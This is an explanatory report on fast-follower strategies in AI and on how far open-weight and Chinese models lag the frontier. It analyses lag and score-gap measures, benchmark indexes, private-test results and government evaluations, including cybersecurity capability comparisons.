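# Fast-follower strategies for catching up to frontier AI capability

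## What following the AI frontier means

A fast follower in artificial intelligence is a project that aims to stay a short, steady time behind the leading laboratories. It saves money by reusing what they have discovered, released or sold access to. The phrase is older than its use for AI. Fortune (2025) applied it to Chinese industry, where following closely helped the country reach parity or even dominance in many fields, such as solar panels and wind turbines. In AI, new leading models appear every few months, so a follower that catches up soon has to do it again.

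Can a project with much less money and computing power than the leading labs stay about six months behind them for years? Some companies have roughly that goal. "Our strategy is to catch up within six months," said Jiang Daxin, founder of the Chinese startup StepFun, in Caixin's *China’s DeepSeek Proves Limited Resources Are No Barrier to Catching Up*. Jiang reasoned that although OpenAI keeps its methods secret, each of its releases proves that an approach works, which spares followers some expensive guessing.

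The frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. A leader is a lab at the frontier, and a follower is a project that aims to stay a set time behind it. Leading labs have models they have not released, so the public frontier (the best model outsiders can use) can trail the internal frontier (the best model any lab has). Followers learn mostly from public models. A project six months behind the public frontier is further behind the internal frontier whenever a lab has a better unreleased model.

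### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for the weights. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text, and often images and sound, through the network and adjust the weights to improve its predictions of the next piece. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but makes a poor assistant.

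Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning is central to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

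Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's o1 at perhaps 4 × 10²⁵, though the o1 figure is a guess. If that guess is right, the follower's model used about a tenth of the leader's training compute.

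Labs spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs. According to Epoch AI, followers such as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Even so, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

Training produces a file of weights. The developer can keep this file and sell access to the model, which makes it a closed model, or publish the file for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases and finds that none provides the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. It also describes an exception,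 a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything. The difference matters because a follower can run and adapt an open-weight model without learning how to make the next one.

### Lag and score gap

Two common measures of how far a follower is behind a leader are the lag and the score gap. The lag is the time between the leader first reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures lag as the number of days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. The score gap is the difference between the leader's and follower's scores on the same test on the same day.

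A follower's gap in score can widen even when its lag in time stays the same. Suppose a leader that has been gaining 10 points a year on an open-ended index gains 10 again in year one, 20 in year two and 30 in year three, and a follower reaches every score exactly six months after the leader.

| Start of | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 95 | 6 months | 5 |
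| Year 2 | 110 | 105 | 6 months | 5 |
| Year 3 | 130 | 120 | 6 months | 10 |
| Year 4 | 160 | 145 | 6 months | 15 |

A follower that stays a fixed time behind the frontier can still fall further behind in score if the frontier speeds up. Something like this can happen on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many tests. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag is therefore a gap of 3 points at the slower pace and 7 at the faster one.

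The opposite error is also possible. When the leader is already close to a test's maximum score, the gap shrinks as the follower's score rises, even if the lag has stayed the same or grown.

If a government sets its target in points, the lag that the target allows can therefore change over time. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that South Korea's national AI model project, launched in 2025, originally aimed for about 95 percent of the performance of leading global models. In the invented example, 95 percent of the leader's score means a lag of six months at the start of year one and just over three months at the start of year four. If the frontier accelerated, the Korean target would tighten in the same way without any decision in Seoul to aim higher.

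### What a follower can take from the leaders

Methods, weights and outputs all pass from leaders to followers, and each saves a different part of the work.

Methods spread through published papers, researchers who change employers or talk to friends, and outsiders who reconstruct a system from what its developer has made public. A follower that learns a method this way skips the research that went into finding it, including the ideas that failed, but still has to make the method work on its own systems and then train a model with it. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's innovation on the day of release would need a new training run of perhaps three months, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

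A project that starts from downloadable weights can skip most or all of pre-training, but it still needs the examples, tasks and graders for post-training. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an account of Chinese labs working this way, in which DeepSeek releases a base model near the frontier and the others close the remaining gap through post-training. This works only while somebody keeps releasing good base models. If the releases stop, a project that has never pre-trained its own model will be in a bad position.

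Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word, but customers of closed models often see only the finished text, and the term now also covers training on that text. Distillation saves much of the labour of producing good worked examples, and some compute, but the follower still has to supply a base model and, increasingly, run its own reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks distillation is becoming less important because post-training now relies more on a model's own trial and error than on finding the smartest teacher.

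Adding up these savings and subtracting them from the leader's costs would be a mistake, because leaders benefit from some of the same channels. They read the followers' papers, download their models and hire their researchers. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each channel helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. A trick that doubles every lab's efficiency doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in compute. Distillation does best on this test, because the lab with the strongest model has no stronger outside model to learn from. Epoch AI still doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

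### Three different aims

Catching up can mean overtaking the leaders, staying a fixed time behind them, or matching an older capability at low cost. These goals need very different resources, and success at one is only weak evidence about the others.

Matching an old capability is the easiest way to follow the frontier, because it gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test. Better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training it from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. As the price of a given performance falls, more people can afford it, which the paper calls the access effect. But the same improvements also have a performance effect, because a given budget buys a better model than before, and the leaders have the largest budgets.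 OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, but by 2023 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4, at a reported cost of up to $100 million. Mosaic had made real progress but was still far from the frontier.

Tasks with a performance ceiling are an exception. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and extra spending can hardly improve on that, so everyone else eventually catches up. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage on such tasks to gradually disappear.

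Staying a fixed time behind the frontier is much harder than matching one old model. The follower has to keep advancing at the leaders' pace, and it benefits from falling training costs only to the extent that they fall during the lag. A follower six months behind gets six months of cost reductions, however long its project has been running. If the leaders' budgets grow quickly, the follower's probably has to grow too.

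Of the routes that Epoch AI considers, only producing original innovations faster than the leaders do gives a lab a chance of overtaking them, while copying and distilling mainly help it catch up. Catching up may still be worthwhile as preparation, since a lab close to the frontier needs a smaller breakthrough to get past it.

South Korea shows how easily the aims can be confused. The original project was meant to produce a frontier model by the standards of the time, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Some followers may not be aiming for the frontier. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that Chinese AI companies are trying to industrialise the use of AI, with cheap open models and quick applications, rather than to build the best model. If so, a growing lag would not mean they had failed by their own standards,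 and it would be a poor guide to what a follower determined to reach the frontier could do.

### What makes a gap stable

A lag is stable if it stays about the same for years while the frontier moves, and if something restores it after a disturbance such as a sudden breakthrough by a leader. Two equal measurements a year apart do not establish this, because they could match by chance.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of two rival AI powers, contains a mechanism that would do the pulling. The leader advances at speed *v*. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap every month. So each month the gap changes by

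*v* − *a* − *d* × gap.

When the gap is wide there is a lot to copy and the follower speeds up. When it is narrow there is little left to copy and the follower slows down. The gap settles where the forces balance, at (*v* − *a*)/*d*. Dividing by the leader's speed turns this into a lag in months:

stable lag = (1 − *a*/*v*)/*d*.

If a follower's own research would move it at a fifth of the leader's speed, and diffusion closes 13 percent of the gap each month, its lag settles at about six months. If the leader doubles its speed and the follower's own research does not improve, the lag rises only to about seven months, although the score gap more than doubles. If the rate of diffusion halves instead, the lag rises to about twelve months. For such a follower, the flow of knowledge from the leader matters far more than its own research.

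Diffusion also shrinks to zero as the gap closes, so a follower can never overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. This agrees with Epoch AI's view that copying alone does not win. For the same reason, the lag understates how long the follower would need to reach today's frontier if the leader stopped. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch up, because there would be no new advances to copy.

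The six and twelve months are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan derives the strength of diffusion from them instead of measuring it. A more serious problem is that, in the model, a fixed share of the gap closes each month whatever the follower spends. Real followers need compute to turn a known method into a working model. Whether a real gap is stable depends largely on whether *d* stays constant. If the leaders' compute pulls far enough ahead, or if they publish less and restrict access to their best models, *d* will probably fall and the lag will grow. The leader's speed may also change, especially if AI systems take over more of the research.

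### Who follows today

The best-known followers are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and MiniMax. They are also among the main developers of open-weight models, so followers and open-weight developers overlap heavily. The two groups are not identical, though, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Mistral, the leading French developer, favours open weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) connects this with France's aim of AI sovereignty.

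Some programmes have state backing. South Korea has earmarked 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for a frontier project that begins in 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government expects to spend 3.9 trillion won of that on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data, and participating companies must match the public money. The stated goal is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, which are themselves followers, so Korea would not be aiming for the frontier itself, at least at first. In Britain, the company Cosine has signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a model called Lumen Sovereign on the Isambard-AI supercomputer (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). Other proposals would have several countries build a follower together.

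Governments are interested mainly because they do not want to depend on foreign companies for something so important. In the summer of 2026, the US briefly restricted exports of several advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, describes how this pushed South Korea to plan its own cybersecurity model. Governments also want standing and influence. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with dedicated computing. Lambert expects open models to be the only way for most of the others to get started.

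## How far open and Chinese models trail on general indexes

No single test can measure the lag over several years, because older models score near zero on tests hard enough for the newest models, and the newest models get almost everything right on older tests. Researchers therefore rely on indexes that combine many tests, mainly Epoch AI's ECI and the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On both indexes, the best open-weight models were roughly three to six months behind the public frontier in 2026, but the indexes show different trends in the lag before then.

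### Turning many tests into one score

The ECI rests on a statistical model like the ones examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability *C*. Each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which is large if the test separates weak models from strong ones sharply. The predicted share of correct answers is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known test results. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 should get half the questions right, one at 150 should get 73 percent, and one at 165 should get 98 percent. Above that level, the test can barely distinguish between models. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. The units are arbitrary,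 and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

New results change the fit, so existing scores change too. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in the table Epoch AI published that October and 140.6 in the one it published in May 2026. On the October scores, the first closed model to match K2 was o1-mini, which is ten months older. On the May scores, it was o1, which is seven months older than K2, so the revision alone shortened the measured lag by three months.

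### Working out one lag

The strict measure of a lag is the number of days between the follower's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 in the May table. GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all from the second half of 2025, fall just short at about 150. The first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

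The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, so the score gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the gap rose to 7.8 points, while the time lag grew by three days.

These scores are uncertain. Taken at face value, the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, hardly constrains its lag. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 would be the first closed model to have matched it, and the lag would be more than eight months. At the top, Kimi K2.6 would have beaten every closed model then on sale.

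That is too pessimistic, because the errors are partly shared. The intervals for nearly all the recent leading models extend about three points down and eight points up, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is in the scale itself and would move leader and follower together. Epoch AI therefore compares models in pairs. It resamples the test results many times, refits the index each time, and checks how often the follower scores higher than a given leader.

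The measured lag depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI counts a follower as caught up if it is ahead in at least 5 percent of the redrawn versions, meaning that the leader is not almost certainly better. Under this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. If the follower's central estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the average is six months.

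Six months looks like the better figure. The score gap over the same period averaged 8 points (7 to 11, with 90 percent confidence), which is about seven months of progress at the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year. The 5 percent rule also makes it easier for a follower to count as level if it has taken fewer tests, because its score is less certain.

### Open-weight models since 2024

In November 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones in both performance and training compute. In October 2025, it found an average lag of 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and a score gap of 7 points. In early 2026, the lag was four months and the score gap was 8 points.

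The three estimates are not really a series, so they are weak evidence of a steep fall followed by a slight rise. The October average starts in January 2023, so it covers much of the period for which the older estimate gave a one-year lag. The October figure also averages over capability levels, while the May figure averages over days. The half-month difference between those two figures is far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

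For a fairer comparison, the table below applies the same rule to every model, using the May 2026 scores. It shows the strict lag and score gap on release day for each model that Epoch AI lists as open-weight and that set a new open-weight record between May 2024 and April 2026.

| Released | Open-weight model | Developer's country | ECI | First closed model to match it | Lag (months) | Score gap |
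|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | China | 124.4 | GPT-4 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| Jun 2024 | Qwen2-72B | China | 125.7 | GPT-4 | 14.8 | 3.2 |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | US | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Sep 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | China | 129.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Dec 2024 | Phi-4 | US | 131.2 | o1-preview | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | China | 133.1 | o1-preview | 3.4 | 9.7 |
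| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 139.9 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (update) | China | 142.2 | o1 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B (update) | China | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | China | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | China | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 6.1 |

The fourteen-month lags at the top are partly an artefact of a long gap between record scores. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no closed model with a score in the table beat it until Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. (GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, has no score.) Because of that gap, a tiny difference in score can change the lag by almost a year. Qwen2-72B missed GPT-4's score by a quarter of a point, and a third of a point more would have cut its lag from nearly fifteen months to under four. The recent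 figures are less sensitive to small score differences, but they can still shift. Kimi K2.5 beat OpenAI's o3-pro by less than a tenth of a point, and its lag would be 7.6 months if it had fallen short.

Even with those allowances, the lag was only one to three and a half months from mid-2024 to January 2025, and it has mostly been longer since. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzes 17 benchmarks, also finds the smallest gap around January 2025, but it finds longer lags on private tests than on public ones.

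### Why the lag jumps

An open model's lag is smallest on the day it is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind when it came out in January 2026. By 19 April the lag had grown to 255 days, and the next day Kimi K2.6 cut it to 153, so measurements taken one day apart would have differed by more than three months.

A leader's release, by contrast, widens the score gap at once, while the time lag keeps growing steadily unless the follower had drawn level. In the summer of 2024, one had. Epoch AI rates Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. On the May 2026 scores, that release widened the gap from one point to nearly eight in a day.

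The last few months of any such series are also provisional, because a new model gets a score only after it has been run on enough tests. In October 2025, the index had no score for the July version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The later table puts that version 3.6 points above the best open model that had a score then, so the gap had looked wider than it was.

### Chinese models

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. This comparison uses a different rule again, counting two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, so it comes from the same period when the frontier was flat.

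Chinese models trail by seven months and open ones by three or four. Most of the difference arises because the open-weight estimates use a more forgiving rule and because some of the best open models were American until late 2024, so it is weak evidence that being Chinese matters more than being open. On the day Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, the best open model was one month behind, while the best Chinese model in the table, Qwen2-72B, had still not quite matched GPT-4, which was 16 months old.

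Chinese models have set every open-weight record in the table since DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The best Chinese model has also nearly always been open, although Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus briefly outscored the open models around the start of April 2026. So from 2025 on, the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag measure almost the same thing. Since December 2025, the strict open-weight lag has ranged from five to seven and a half months, which is close to the Chinese average.

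Followers outside China have done worse. Meta went from one month behind with Llama 3.1-405B to almost seven with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Mistral was about five months behind with Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 and about eight with Mistral Medium 3, which it did not release openly, in May 2025. Meta and Mistral may be more relevant precedents than DeepSeek for a project based in Europe or spread over several countries.

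### The second index

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the strict release-day rule to version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Of 324 open models, 23 set a record when they came out. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, fell to a low of 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and stood at 3.4 months with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June.

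So the lag has shrunk since 2024 on one index and grown on the other. The two estimates differ most for DeepSeek-V3, which was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 3.4 months behind on the ECI. The first closed model to reach its score was Claude 3 Opus on the Artificial Analysis index and o1-preview on the ECI.

The ECI is probably the better guide to 2024. The Artificial Analysis index scores every model on today's hard tests, and yaroslavvb warns that the oldest models score near the bottom of the scale, where their order is noisy. The ECI can also use easier tests, on which the models of that time differed. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* (August 2026) similarly divides the history into eras and judges Meta's Llama 2, for example, by the benchmarks that mattered in mid-2023. If the 9.8-month gap is mostly an artefact, then much of the improvement since is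 too.

That objection is weaker for 2026, and the Artificial Analysis lags are still shorter than the strict ECI ones. Newer figures are similar. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Its American rival, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about twice as far.

Score gaps fluctuate more. On 17 June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. By 1 September, according to Mozilla, the best open model trailed the leader by three points on that index and by five on the ECI. Mozilla says this is because the gap "resets every release cycle", so a single day's gap is weak evidence of a trend.

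Narrower measures mostly give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3 on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. An exception is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Using data from the evaluator METR, Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months on this measure, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. None of the release-day lags on either index suggests that open models are catching up that fast, so the difference in doubling times may well be noise.

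### Is the lag stable?

Since early 2025 the lag has shown no clear trend. Strict release-day lags on the ECI range from three to seven and a half months, and the last three get progressively shorter. The 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis range from two to three and a half months. These figures fit a constant lag, but they also fit one that grows or shrinks by a month or two a year, because the choice of index and measurement rule changes the estimate by more than that. The data do rule out the best open models having fallen a year behind, even though frontier progress sped up over the period.

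But the best open model comes from different developers over time. When one falls behind, another takes the lead. DeepSeek was one month behind with R1 in January 2025 and seven and a half months behind with V3.2 in December. By 23 April 2026, the day before it released V4 Pro, its best scored model was more than twelve months behind. A government that had relied on DeepSeek alone would have seen a much less stable lag than the index shows.

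Moonshot's record is encouraging. It released Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 between July 2025 and April 2026, with strict lags of 6.8, 6.7, 5.7 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that a single company can stay about six months behind the frontier on public tests for at least nine months. However, Moonshot was chosen with hindsight from a field in which Meta and Mistral fell further behind.

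Moonshot managed this by releasing a better model every three or four months, but its lag still grew to between eight and eleven months before each release. A project's average lag is its lag on release day plus half the interval between releases, so a project that released one model a year would have to match the frontier on release day to average six months behind.

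## How far they trail on unpublished and government tests

Many of the tests behind the general indexes are public, so developers can study the questions in advance. The best open models have mostly been somewhat further behind on unpublished and government-run tests, usually by four to ten months.

### How a public test can flatter a follower

Questions and answers from public tests circulate on the web, where developers collect training text. A model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Filters catch only some of this contamination.

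A developer can also train towards a test without using its questions. It writes thousands of similar tasks, trains on them, checks the public score and repeats. The model gets better at that kind of task, but its score rises faster than its other abilities. The developer then decides which results to publish.

Leaders do all this too, so public tests understate the lag only if followers do more of it. Suppose the best closed models gain five points a month on some test. A follower that gets ten points more than they do from training towards the test will look two months closer to the frontier than it is.

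A held-out test, whose questions are not public, reduces the problem but rarely removes it, because an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model.

### Seventeen benchmarks compared

The 17-benchmark study mentioned in the previous section compares nine public tests with eight private ones. It sets a series of thresholds for each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The study includes about 110 such crossings, after excluding cases where an untested model had probably crossed the threshold earlier.

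The latest lags are 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On both sets, the measured lag has grown since its low point around January 2025. The two sets share no tests, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real.

These lags cannot be compared directly with the strict release-day lags on the ECI, because a new open model often crosses several thresholds at once, and closed models may have crossed the lower ones long before. A score of about 40 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, would give a lag of five months at the highest thresholds and eight or nine at lower ones. But the study uses the same threshold rule for both kinds of test, so the rule alone does not explain the roughly four-month difference between them.

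Faulty hosting might explain part of the lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions private often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run the open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Those companies sometimes introduce faults that lower a model's scores. Testing several hosts helps, but small faults are hard to detect. Such faults would lengthen the lag mainly on private tests.

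Other biases could also make the lag look longer. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and closed developers' services have handled some ARC questions. Both could have raised closed models' scores. Most benchmarks also test more closed models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model will reach a given score early by chance. The extra lag on private tests is probably real, but four months may overstate it.

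The study also suggests that the lag is even longer on real work, because large closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. This is plausible, but the benchmark data cannot confirm it.

### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, avoids the hosting problem by running open models on cloud servers it controls. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

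CAISI's method resembles the ECI's, but it uses single questions instead of whole tests and leaves out the slopes. CAISI fitted it to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put capability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model most closely matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

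DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. Those scores seem accurate, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs into other programming languages, and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

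CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. But the overall result still depends on its decision to weight subjects equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine that CAISI reported for the model, so it counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

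In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for Zhipu's model, which performed about as well as the six-month-old GPT-5.2. Some of the improvement may come from a change of tests, since the GLM-5.2 results do not include abstract reasoning. The gaps on individual tests vary enormously:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (translating programs) | Unpublished | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |
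| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | Public | 74.5 | 79.0 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 |

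Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored far below the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60 percent.

CAISI's results are weak evidence that the lag is growing. Its report on DeepSeek puts the usual American lead at roughly eight months but doesn't claim that the lead is growing, and its next assessment found a lag of six months. The ECI also shows no clear trend since early 2025. The 17-benchmark study does find growth, but it starts when DeepSeek-R1 had just brought the lag to its minimum. The simplest reading is that the lag rose during 2025 and has since been roughly flat.

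### Cybersecurity

Governments test hacking skills more closely than most other abilities, because an open model with strong hacking skills cannot be recalled. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

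The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, on which each model had five attempts. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

The longer figure comes from simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

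AISI gave every model the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but token prices differ between models. At list prices, a full run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 70 attempts with the weaker model. Repeated attempts might shorten the lag in practice, at least where one success is enough.

AISI's evidence that the lag was shrinking came from matching open models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. It therefore left out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

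Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, went a long way towards catching up. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives its launch score on ExploitBench as 54.4 percent, compared with the 57.2 percent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though the test set-ups may have differed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also compare the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has argued for restricting such models, but here they conceded that a rival had largely caught up.

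GLM-5.3 beat the newer Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, by 84.5 percent to 83.8. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open model but behind the leading models.

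Epoch AI's cyber index, a combined score, gives a longer lag than CyberGym does. Epoch published the figure for GLM-5.3 in October, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), describes the model's score as about equal to the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If that counts back from October, the lag was closer to four or five months when Zhipu released the model in August. That would agree with AISI's range and with the comparison to Mythos Preview, so the cyber lag probably did not grow much after the April jumps.

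AISI and CAISI test the American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get versions that block many hacking requests. The cyber lag is therefore measured against what the leaders have built, and open models may be much closer to the best that outsiders can get for hacking.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its test results since then range from level with the frontier to well behind it. On GPQA Diamond, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93.5 percent for the model, against 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three scores are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly show a lag if there were one.

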